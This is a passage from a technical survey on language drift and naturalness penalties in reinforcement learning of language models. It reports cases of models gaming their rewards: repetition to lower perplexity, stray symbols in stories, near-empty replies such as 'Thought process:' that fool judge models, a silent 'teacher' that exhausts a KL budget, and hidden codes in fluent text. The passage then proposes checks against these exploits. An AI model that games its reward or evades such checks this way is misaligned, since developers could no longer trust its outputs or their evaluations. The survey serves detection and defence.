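Every sweep assumes that some weight gives natural text at an acceptable cost in reward. Sullivan and Koller argue that this may become impossible on the hardest tasks. They define the language drift of a generator $\pi$ as

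$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt $x$. Nobody can compute $P$, so the proofs treat it as fixed but unknown. They also assume that $P$ gives every possible text some probability, however small.

By Theorem 1, training on outcome-only reward sets no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a generator that, for each prompt, more and more often produces the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be right. Its reward never falls below the starting level, but the probability of all other reasoning shrinks towards zero, so drift grows without limit. The same argument would work if the generator settled on the most natural reasoning, because drift here includes loss of variety.

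By Theorem 2, supervised fine-tuning limits how far the model can drift from human language, provided that the loss never rises above its starting value. The limit depends on the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. That ratio could be enormous, so the limit is finite but may be far too high to matter. Sullivan and Koller accept that a supervised run can drift more than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

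For any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum reward (Theorem 3). The proof starts from a perfect generator, which always gives the most likely right answer. People sometimes give answers that this generator never gives, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of it into the best generator within the limit raises the reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the limit, or the generator it was mixed into would not have been the best.

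### The experiments behind them

The experiments on three small models address the first two theorems and the hypothesis that new tasks cause drift. Supervised training gave Llama and Gemma higher accuracy than reinforcement learning did. Higher accuracy might by itself have made the reasoning easier to follow, so Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. In the table, a legibility gap is the area between the curves for reinforcement learning and supervised training, measured across the points where the researchers cut the reasoning short. A negative gap means the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder for other models to follow.

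| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gap for readers from the same training method, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

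Matching accuracy didn't shrink the legibility gaps for Llama and Gemma, so accuracy doesn't explain them. The reasoning from Qwen's runs, by contrast, became much easier for other Qwen runs to follow than the supervised runs' reasoning was.

The researchers also tested whether the models used their written reasoning. In nearly all runs, the final answer became more probable as the model received more of its own reasoning. Swapping in reasoning of similar length from another problem made the answer much less probable. Some doubt remains because the outside readers were instruction-tuned models, which may have seen solutions in the style of the supervised examples during their own training.

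### How much reward a limit on drift costs

Sullivan and Koller conclude from Theorem 3 that developers can't constrain drift without harming performance. They acknowledge that they have not established how quickly the achievable reward rises with drift, and they have not tested the theorem experimentally.

A short calculation limits the loss. Suppose a generator writes as a person would with probability $\mu$ and otherwise follows the perfect generator. It gives every text at least $\mu$ times its human probability, so its drift is at most $-\ln \mu$. With a drift limit of $\varepsilon$ nats, it can set $\mu = e^{-\varepsilon}$, and so

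$$R_{\max} - R_{\varepsilon} \le e^{-\varepsilon}\,(R_{\max} - R_{\text{human}}),$$

where $R_{\varepsilon}$ is the highest reward within the limit. A limit of 4.6 nats per output therefore loses at most 1% of the gap between human and perfect performance, and a limit of 6.9 nats at most 0.1%. Some reward is always lost, as Theorem 3 requires, but the amount can be tiny. The calculation shows only that such a generator exists, and training may not find it.

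The loss is small partly because the limit is permissive. If the perfect generator in the mixture filled its reasoning with gibberish, the combined generator would write gibberish 99% of the time and still have a drift of at most 4.6 nats.

Drift can also come from the answers alone. A generator that reasons exactly as people do but never gives a wrong answer has infinite drift, because people sometimes give wrong answers. Sullivan and Koller concede this, but reply that on a task people usually fail, such a generator would give right answers after wrong reasoning, so the meaning of the reasoning must have changed.

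Their reply is convincing for problems that people almost never reason through correctly. On other problems, a generator can write the kinds of correct solutions that people already write, but more often. If people solve 60% of the problems and the generator writes like the successful ones 99% of the time, its drift is only about 1.2 nats, and a person could have written every output.

A low count of low-probability tokens doesn't bound drift, because drift is an average over texts that people write, while the count and the KL penalty depend on texts that the generator writes. Suppose people use two phrasings equally often, and the generator uses the first in all but one of every ten billion outputs. If the reference model matches human usage, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats and the count can be zero, but the drift is 10.8 nats and grows without limit as the second phrasing becomes rarer in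 the generator's outputs.

Low drift doesn't guarantee a low count of unlikely tokens either. A generator that writes gibberish half the time and writes like a person the other half has a drift of at most 0.69 nats, but half of its outputs are full of unlikely tokens.

Theorem 3 therefore doesn't prove that a count penalty must reduce reward. If every prompt has at least one correct output within the tolerance, a generator can in principle earn the full reward and incur no penalty. Experiments are needed to determine whether training finds those outputs and how much it slows down in the process.

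### The language reward in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* measured how much one readability constraint reduced performance. The developers added a language-consistency reward, the share of reasoning words in the target language, directly to the rest of the reward. Reasoning with 10% of its words in another language gets a language-consistency reward of 0.9 instead of 1, and even one foreign word lowers it.

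The developers tested the measure by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency in the model's reasoning stayed stable throughout training with the measure and gradually declined without it. With the measure, the model scored about the same on a maths benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. The developers accepted the lower coding score because people preferred the more readable output.

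The slight drop on one of the two benchmarks is consistent with Theorem 3, as Sullivan and Koller say, but one would also expect such a drop from adding almost any second objective. They also note that mixing languages may not be drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too.

They cite stronger evidence from Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of leading models considerably harmed performance. This suggests that some illegible text helps the models reason. However, deleting passages from finished reasoning doesn't show whether a model could be trained to do the same reasoning in plain words.

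### Tokens that have to depart from the reference

Some tasks require a generator to write tokens that its reference model would not choose. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud studied this by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to $N$ digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

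Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to process the extra digit. The model was prone to treating the number as shorter, and whenever it got one of these tokens wrong, the final answer was wrong too. On a scale from 0 to 1, its certainty on these tokens was 0.33 below the average for other tokens when it had learned three-digit numbers, and 0.13 below when it had learned seven-digit numbers.

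An ordinary KL penalty discourages these necessary departures along with all the others. The researchers therefore multiplied each token's KL term by the reference model's certainty, raised to a power:

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H_t}{H_{\max}}\right)^{b} \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $H_t$ is the reference model's entropy at that position and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy. If the power is 10, for example, 90% of the KL term remains at a certainty of 0.99 but less than 3% at 0.7.

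A model that knew seven-digit numbers learned to add eight-digit ones significantly more accurately with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right critical token often fell back to its initial level. The weighted penalty did better over a wide range of powers, but the evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task.

Counting unlikely tokens and penalising only those beyond a tolerance is another way to leave room for such departures. If the reference model is merely uncertain, the right token may well stay above the probability threshold and incur no penalty. If the model is confidently wrong, the first few departures still fall within the tolerance. The certainty-weighted KL doesn't help there, because it penalises a departure most when the reference is confident, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't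 address overconfidence. But a long solution that needs many departures can exceed a tolerance meant for names and numbers, and the task reward will then stall.

### The dispute over low-probability tokens

Researchers disagree about whether training should protect unlikely tokens or give them less weight. Lp-Reg, a method from Huang and colleagues, protects a token only if it is among the least likely 0.5% or 1% in the batch, lies above a cutoff for noise and appears in an output with a below-average reward. It uses a forward KL term to keep the generator from pushing the probability of these plausible alternatives towards zero.

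With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% on five maths benchmarks, against 57.51% for the next-best method. Removing the noise cutoff made training collapse. A general entropy bonus, which encourages all unlikely tokens alike, lowered the average from 57.43% to 50.40%. On a 32-billion-parameter model, training with Lp-Reg stayed stable for 3,000 steps.

In *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach with TR-GRPO, which gives unlikely tokens less weight and likely ones more. They argue that unlikely tokens produce larger gradients and can dominate an update, although many are generic words such as "particular" that another word could replace. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 0.39 to 0.63 on logic puzzles, and the score on questions that require several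 searches rose from 13.84 to 27.29. Reversing the weights gave no clear improvement over ordinary GRPO.

Lp-Reg and TR-GRPO conflict less than they seem to. In a wrong answer, ordinary training pushes down the probability of every token, including a useful "wait". Lp-Reg counteracts this for selected tokens, and TR-GRPO weakens it for all unlikely ones. The methods differ more on correct answers, where Lp-Reg leaves the update unchanged and TR-GRPO reinforces unlikely tokens less. The research groups also used different models and mostly different tasks, so their scores don't show which approach is better.

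Both methods use the generator's own probabilities, so neither result shows whether to penalise tokens that are unlikely under a frozen reference model. A word can be unlikely under one model and likely under the other. The results do suggest also tracking reflective words in a sweep. In R1-Zero, a set of these words, including "wait", "however" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent during training, and "wait" surged only after step 8,000. If such words grow more common in the run without a penalty but not in the penalised runs, the developer should check how often they fall below the threshold, and lower the threshold or exempt them before changing the penalty weight.

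## How text can satisfy the penalty without being natural

Even with a sensible weight, the penalty only pushes the generator towards text with few unlikely tokens, which can be natural or very unnatural. No known training run has used the full formula, so the evidence on exploits comes from similar measures. Researchers have seen repetition score as highly likely text, reference models rate nonsense as likely, short odd strings appear in otherwise ordinary prose, and odd behaviour add little to the penalty once it has started. The formula also allows two other exploits, keeping tokens just above the threshold and padding the output, but neither has been reported in training.

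### Repetition

A repeated phrase soon becomes likely, because language models tend to copy from their context. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by giving a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more likely than the first time. Further repetitions raised the probabilities until they levelled off. People seldom write this way. In the model's Wikipedia training text, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

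In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how repetition affects perplexity. They repeated the last few tokens of 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and scored the results with GPT-2 large.

| Change to each passage | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 | 70.2% |
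| Last 5 tokens repeated once | 50.2 | 39.2% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 3 times | 14.4 | 0% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

A few passages with very high perplexities dominate the first averages, so repeating one token lowered the average even though perplexity rose in most passages. With ten repeated tokens, the effect is clear, since nearly every passage had lower perplexity despite becoming worse to read.

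Repetition can lower an average penalty by adding likely tokens, but it can't remove unlikely tokens from a count, so it doesn't help the generator keep the count within a fixed tolerance. A penalty on the count still does nothing to stop repetition when the task reward increases with it or is unaffected by it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories, with a language model as the judge. When the judge scored each story against a fixed list of criteria, a measure of repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 to 13.58. With their own method, which compares stories in pairs and adds the criteria gradually, it fell to 7.52.

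Copying the prompt can similarly satisfy the penalty if the reference model is given the prompt. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had a Pythia model continue Wikipedia excerpts on four technical subjects and collected every run of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9. About 21% of these runs repeated part of the prompt. A generator could therefore fill an answer with pieces of the question with almost no risk of a penalty.

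The usual fix is to check directly for repeated word sequences. Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Align-SLM* when training a model to continue recorded speech. They transcribed several generated continuations of each recording and taught the model to prefer the one with the lowest perplexity. Because meaningless repetition can have extremely low perplexity, they first excluded continuations in which too many two-word sequences occurred more than once. They set the cutoff by comparing generated continuations with real ones.

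The filter seems to have worked, because perplexity fell from 114.9 to 52.1 while repetition also fell slightly. But the speech made little more sense than before. GPT-4o's rating of the continuations rose only from 1.82 to 1.85, and accuracy at choosing the right ending for a story dropped from 69.7% to 67.7%. When Lin and colleagues replaced perplexity with a language model's ratings of meaning, the GPT-4o rating rose to 2.06 and the accuracy to 74.2%.

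The developer could also train the reference model against repetition before freezing it. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on artificial texts that repeat one sentence over and over, training it to multiply each token's probability by a fixed factor at every repetition. With an illustrative factor of 0.5, a token that starts at 0.2 would fall below a threshold of 0.001 at the eighth repetition, so the penalty would not count it before then. Because that is slow, a direct check is still the better first choice. Strong models also produce loops. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one from Gemini 2.5 Pro running inside a code editor.

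### Text that only the reference model finds natural

Any reference model gives some nonsense a high probability. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) searched for such text with nine language models. They replaced words one at a time in natural eight-word sentences, making each sentence less likely under one model while keeping it at least as likely as the original under another. They then asked 100 native English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter.

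In an experiment by Golan and colleagues, GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a higher log-probability (−40.45) than "You can reach his stories on an instant" (−64.92), but all ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence. People systematically preferred the natural originals, even when strong models rated the altered versions as at least as likely. Counting unlikely tokens might still catch some of these altered sentences. If the scores are natural logarithms, a sentence with a total of −40.45 could contain up to five tokens with probabilities below 0.001, but Golan and colleagues reported totals, not counts.

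In each pair, a second model had rejected the nonsense, but the search was set up to find sentences that one of the two models would reject. The result therefore doesn't show that using two reference models would help, because training a generator against both would push it towards text that both accept.

A former member of the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that a search can exploit errors in two models at once. The team was looking for realistic texts that a classifier would wrongly label as free of injury, so the search also favoured text to which a generative model assigned a high probability. When that model was small, such as GPT-Neo, and the threshold was badly tuned, the search often produced seemingly random words that the generative model rated as fairly likely and the classifier rated low for injury.

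This is an informal recollection without figures, but the set-up is close to a naturalness penalty. The classifier corresponds to the source of the task reward, and the generative model corresponds to the reference. The report suggests using a larger reference model and testing the threshold on text from an actual search as well as on human writing. People can easily spot a random string of words that passes the threshold, so reading the highest-reward samples should reveal the problem early.

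### Spending the tolerance on one odd string

The program doesn't check which tokens use up the tolerance. If one strange string raises the task reward, the generator can use the whole tolerance on that string and write plain prose around it.

Motwani and colleagues give an example that looks like this, although their training had no such penalty. The model trained on a fixed list of criteria wrote a story about a woman who "had covered small-town oddities for", followed by two underscores, a plus sign, a hash and a dash, and then "lost heirlooms, missing cats". The rest of the passage reads normally. They call the symbols reward hacking, but don't report how often the symbols appeared or how much they raised the score. A string that short would probably fit within the penalty's tolerance for a whole story.

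A few tokens can earn a lot of reward. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that accept or reject a response by comparing it with a known right answer. In one training run, the generator's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it, and the judge kept accepting them. On one set of questions from many subjects, that judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time and a single colon 49.2% of the time. GPT-4o accepted them 28.9% and 4.7% of the time, respectively.

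The KL divergence rose sharply during the collapsed run, so a KL penalty would have penalised the change. A penalty based on a count of unlikely tokens probably wouldn't have, because "Thought process:" is a plausible way to begin an answer.

Correcting the reward is the more thorough fix. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong, and added them to the judge's training data. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty responses, although the larger one still accepted a single comma 5.1% of the time on one dataset. The judges' agreement with human judgements stayed high.

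Within the tolerance, the developer can limit the number of unlikely tokens in a row, using the longest runs in human text as a guide. The developer can also add a second, much lower threshold with no tolerance. This could be the one-in-a-million cutoff from the CWM rule, applied to the frozen reference model's probabilities. Stray symbols in the middle of a sentence may well fall below it, but a rare surname might too. This threshold therefore also needs testing on human text.

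### Priming the reference model

Odd text becomes more likely under the reference model as it accumulates. Xu and colleagues repeated a "sentence" of randomly chosen tokens, beginning "fría backed rounds", and the probability of "rounds" rose with almost every repetition. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports similar effects in models of up to 30 billion parameters, and finds that one repeated token is enough to start them. The effect is weaker for random tokens than for sentences that were likely to begin with, so repetition should help a shorthand made of ordinary words more than it helps gibberish.

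Repeating an odd phrase can greatly reduce the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that a 500-token output uses a ten-token odd phrase 20 times, and only the tokens in the first two uses fall below the threshold. The phrase makes up 200 of the 500 tokens, but only 20 are counted as unlikely, which a tolerance of 4% allows without penalty.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern with a limit on KL divergence. The generator played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student. Each exchange earned a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive the student's reply sounded. The generator's KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token transcript.

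The generator, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, with a reward of about 0.5. Starting the silence used up most of the KL budget, but continuing it used very little, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence once it had begun. With a budget of 20 nats, the generator also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's transcripts over those of the 20-nat generator in 88.7% of comparisons.

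In longer transcripts with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token. Counting unlikely tokens would hardly have been stricter. If the generator gives each token it writes a probability near 1, a budget of 20 nats allows two tokens with a reference probability of about 0.00005 each, and a count of 2 is within the tolerance used in the earlier examples.

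To limit priming, the program can record each unlikely token with the word before it, and count the pair again whenever it reappears in the output. This would also count a recurring surname every time, so the developer has to apply the same rule to the human texts when setting the tolerance, and perhaps exempt names that appear in the prompt. The rule wouldn't have helped much against the silent teacher, whose line breaks are ordinary tokens. A minimum reply length is a more practical defence in that case.

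### Staying just above the threshold

With a threshold of 0.001, a token of probability 0.0011 incurs no penalty. Fifty such tokens have a total surprisal of 50 × 6.81, or about 341 nats, compared with 125 nats for the ordinary 50-token text in the earlier examples. The perplexity is 909 instead of about 12, but the count of penalised tokens and the summed surprisal above the threshold are both zero.

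Such a text would probably read like a list of loosely connected words. The generator would have many to choose from, since up to 1,000 tokens can have a probability of at least 0.001 at the same position. Training would favour such text only if unusual words increased the generator's reward. In that case, the penalty would push the generator towards words just above the threshold, but not towards more likely ones.

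A KL penalty does lower the reward for this text. If the generator is nearly certain of each token, the KL estimate is close to 341 nats, which gives a penalty of about 17 at a KL weight of 0.05. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty is only 0.34, less than the reward for a correct answer. A developer who uses a weak KL penalty or none can add a second threshold at, say, 0.01, with its own tolerance, or use human text to set an upper limit on average surprisal. Either check would flag the 50-token text.

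### Padding

If the tolerance is a share of the output's length, the generator can raise it by writing more. At 4%, padding a 50-token output to 500 tokens allows 18 more unlikely tokens without penalty. At a penalty weight of 0.2, those tokens would otherwise have added 3.6 to the penalty. Repeated sentences work well as padding because they contain almost no unlikely tokens.

Longer text also tends to have lower perplexity. Wang and colleagues give the example of two sentences about the emperor Nero that have perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined. Length can therefore still affect the penalty if a developer replaces the count with an average.

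One fix is to stop raising the tolerance once the output exceeds the length that the task normally needs. Another is to divide the output into blocks of 50 tokens and give each block its own tolerance, so that padding in one block doesn't let the generator put more unlikely tokens in another. These tolerances have to be looser than the one for a single short text. In the earlier binomial example, about 56% of 500-token human texts would have at least one block over a tolerance of 2. With a tolerance of 4 per block, the share falls to about 3%. Ten blocks could then contain a total of 40 unlikely tokens without penalty, so the whole output still needs its own limit, such as the calibrated 15.

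Some unnatural text incurs little penalty even without an exploit. For example, the translators in Lee and colleagues' game overused frequent words, PROPEL's puzzles converged on sorting, and fluent text can carry a hidden code.

### Why a KL penalty can fail when reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty would catch some of these exploits, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in some conditions it can't prevent even extreme exploitation of the reward. The paper treats the reward as the sum of an output's true quality and an error. The result depends on how quickly very large rewards become rare among the reference model's outputs. The reward's distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises.

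Let $F(t)$ be the share of the reference model's outputs with a reward above $t$. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a high reward level $t$ and a gain $c$.
2. Build a generator that writes outputs with rewards above $t$ a fraction $c/t$ of the time. Within the outputs above $t$, and within those below it, keep the reference model's relative probabilities.
3. The average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of the outputs now earns more than $t$.
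4. The KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{F(t)}$.
5. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises, while the gain remains.

Since $c$ can be any number, the average reward can be arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence. The table shows the KL divergence in nats for a gain of 10 under two illustrative tails, a heavy one with $F(t) = t^{-3}$ and a light one with $F(t) = e^{-t}$.

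| Reward level | How often the generator exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the generator writes like the reference model 99.999% of the time. If the huge rewards come from errors, and true quality has a light tail, average quality stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

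They also prove a more hopeful result. If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the best generator's true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But they doubt that quality and error are independent in practice. Gao and colleagues found that reward models get worse under heavy optimisation, and a link between error and low quality would explain how that happens even with light tails.

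In the researchers' tests, open reward models appeared to have light tails. Starling 7B-alpha, one such model, gave rewards that were close to normally distributed across 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The evidence from random strings of tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with very high rewards. The best one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They note that a stronger search might find worse cases.

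The theorem shows only that such generators exist, and training may not find them. A reward with an upper limit rules them out, so the problem doesn't arise in this form when a program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But capping other rewards can distort them. If a trading system's true profits have a heavy tail, for example, a cap would remove its incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

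*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, which can give more weight to outputs that are far more likely under the generator than under the reference. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps reward inflation bounded for a class of distributions that includes some with heavy tails but excludes power laws such as $t^{-3}$.

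### Why an imitative reference model may permit strange behaviour

The silent teacher illustrates a more general argument by Cohen and colleagues, which holds even without an extreme reward. The developer wants the generator to stay close to what trusted people would do, but can only measure its distance from a model that imitates them. These two distances can be very different. Suppose people never write a certain token, the reference model gives it a probability of 0.001, and the generator copies the reference exactly. The generator's KL divergence from people is then infinite, even though its KL divergence from the reference is zero.

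The theorem concerns an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. It assigns every computer program that could predict human behaviour a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the program's length in bits, and updates these weights as data arrives. Each such program has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The counterpart is $\Delta$ bits longer because it needs extra instructions to recognise the event and find that behaviour.

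Until the event occurs, the program and its twin fit the data equally well, so the twin keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the program's weight. After the event, the imitator as a whole therefore gives the high-reward behaviour a probability of at least roughly $2^{-\Delta}$. A generator can adopt that behaviour with a KL divergence of about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, however long it continues. This holds even if the people in the training data would never act that way. More data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

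The theorem matters only if near-maximal reward is harmful and a short program can describe how to get it. It also assumes an imitator that no one could build, since Solomonoff induction isn't computable. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't confirm the theorem. Silence was simple, but not because it was the best way to earn the reward. The experiment does support the claim that a real language model can assign enough probability to simple, unhuman behaviour for a generator to amplify it. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even that share of real teachers would keep responding to a student's remarks with silence.

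### How far the two arguments apply to a count

A penalty that only counts unlikely tokens can fail even when the error in the reward is not heavy-tailed. Under a KL penalty, the penalty per use of an improbable output rises as the generator writes it more often, which is why the exploits in the construction by Kwa and colleagues stay rare. Under a count alone, the penalty per use stays the same. If the error in the reward is larger than that penalty, and the output would otherwise earn at least as much as the alternatives, the exploit is worth using every time.

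The penalty also has a maximum. With a weight of 0.2 and a tolerance of 2 tokens, a 50-token output can lose at most 9.6 points, even if every token is gibberish. That is less than the 16-point lead that gibberish gained over GPT-5's answers under a learned reward model. A KL penalty has no maximum. Writing a token to which the reference model gives zero probability makes the KL divergence infinite, but adds only 1 to the count of unlikely tokens.

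When the reward is 0 or 1, its error can't exceed 1, so at a weight of 0.2 the penalty on a few tokens beyond the tolerance is enough to outweigh it. Tokens within the tolerance get no penalty, so even a tiny error in the reward can determine which of two outputs scores higher, however different their reference probabilities. A gate or a larger weight can deal with gibberish beyond the tolerance, but gibberish within it requires a more accurate reward or another check on the text.

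The argument about imitation applies here almost unchanged. If the high-reward behaviour is deterministic, its total surprisal under the idealised imitator is at most about $0.69\Delta$ nats. Each token with probability below a threshold of 0.001 accounts for at least 6.91 nats, so the output can contain at most about $\Delta/10$ such tokens, however long it is. A tolerance that grows with length will eventually allow all of them, while a fixed one at least keeps the penalty for switching to that behaviour.

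Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference model, which keeps a set of plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true human distribution is in the set, this probability is never higher than the true one, so staying close to the reference is at least as strict as staying close to people. The probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the generator must ask a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues are wary of substituting a handful of ordinary models where mistakes could be catastrophic.

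For a naturalness penalty, the stakes are usually lower and the substitute is easy to build. The stricter of the two rules for combining reference models counts a token when any model gives it a probability below the threshold, which is the same as using the lowest of their probabilities. This rule would cause more false alarms, so the tolerance would have to be higher.

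## Checking that the text is natural and still means what it says

A low penalty at the end of training is weak evidence that the text is natural, because training pushes the generator towards any text with a low penalty, natural or not. Suppose that 100 of a generator's first 1,000 outputs are unnatural, and the count of unlikely tokens flags 77 of them. If training eliminates outputs like those 77, the count will flag nothing, even though outputs like the other 23 remain. If some of the 23 also earn a high task reward, training will make outputs like them more common.

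The developer therefore needs checks that are not used in training. Using a check to choose between checkpoints also makes it less reliable, though probably much less so than training against it, so it is worth saving at least one check for the end.

### A checking routine

The routine compares the trained generator's outputs on held-out prompts with the starting checkpoint's outputs on the same prompts, and with human texts of the same kind and length.

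1. Score all the texts with a second reference model that training did not use, preferably one from a different developer.
2. Measure repetition within each text, across texts, and between each output and its prompt.
3. Compare how often each token appears in the outputs and in the human texts.
4. Mix the texts, remove the labels, and ask people or a model judge (a language model that grades text) how natural each one is and what it means.
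5. Have another model paraphrase the outputs, then compute the task reward again.

| Check | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Second reference model | Text that exploits errors in the first reference model | Nonsense that both models rate as likely |
| Repetition rates | Loops, padding, stock phrases, copied prompts | Varied gibberish |
| Token frequencies | Overused words, stray punctuation, missing names and figures | Ordinary words with a private meaning |
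| Blind reading | Wording that people find odd or unclear | Fluent falsehoods, codes hidden in ordinary prose |
| Paraphrasing | Reward that depends on the exact wording | Shorthand that the paraphrasing model understands |

Suppose the developer calibrates the settings separately for each reference model, so that 5% of human texts exceed the tolerance under each. Suppose also that the trained outputs exceed it 4% of the time under the first model and 19% under the second (illustrative numbers). The generator has probably learned peculiarities of the first model. But if the starting checkpoint's outputs also exceed the tolerance 19% of the time under the second model, the problem was there before training.

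Checking for repetition across texts matters because each output can look fine by itself. For example, PROPEL's puzzles about sorting would pass any check applied to one puzzle at a time.

To compare token frequencies, the developer can divide each token's share of the outputs by its share of the human texts. If dashes make up 11 of every 1,000 tokens in the outputs and 2 of every 1,000 in the human texts, their ratio is 5.5. A ratio of 0.3 for surnames would mean that most of them have disappeared, which the developer couldn't learn from a count of unlikely tokens. Ratios for rare tokens are noisy, so it makes sense to group names and figures and to ignore other tokens that appear only a few times. This kind of comparison exposed the overuse of common words in the translation game, which image grounding reduced.

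### Reading without knowing the source

People can judge whether text is natural without a formula, but they need to read enough outputs. A reader who sees 50 outputs has a 92% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of them, but only about a 40% chance if it affects 1%. It also helps to ask readers to restate a passage in their own words, because they may accept "the total cost of the dog is $100" as good English and still misunderstand it.

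*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2026) used blind reading to compare the fluency of three models in Norwegian Bokmål. One was trained by reinforcement learning on its own responses, and another was trained on machine-translated examples. Both started from the same Norwegian base model. The third was Mistral Nemo, a multilingual model that also supplied the reward for the reinforcement learning.

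Each model answered 100 prompts, which gave 300 pairs of responses. Five native speakers read every pair in random order and chose the more fluent response or marked the two as equal. This took each of them about 15 to 20 hours. A model earned one point for a pair if more speakers preferred its response, and half a point for a tie.

| Model | Against reinforcement learning | Against translated examples | Against Mistral Nemo | Average |
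|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | – | 67.5% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| Translated examples | 32.5% | – | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 8.2% | 12.5% | – | 10.3% |

About a third of the comparisons between the top two models were ties. With 100 pairs, the 67.5% figure is uncertain by roughly 7 percentage points either way, so the advantage is probably real. The reinforcement learning also included a KL penalty, which may account for some of the advantage. The penalty used the full next-token distributions at each position instead of only the sampled token's probability, which makes the estimate less noisy with little extra computation.

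Because human reading is slow, Samuel and colleagues also trained a fluency scorer. They trained it on pairs of texts in which one was better, such as a language learner's sentence and its corrected version, or a Norwegian sentence and the result of translating it into English and back. When the annotators agreed on a winner, the scorer chose the same response 85.5% of the time. Individual annotators matched the consensus 83.2% of the time, excluding ties, so the scorer was about as reliable as one annotator.

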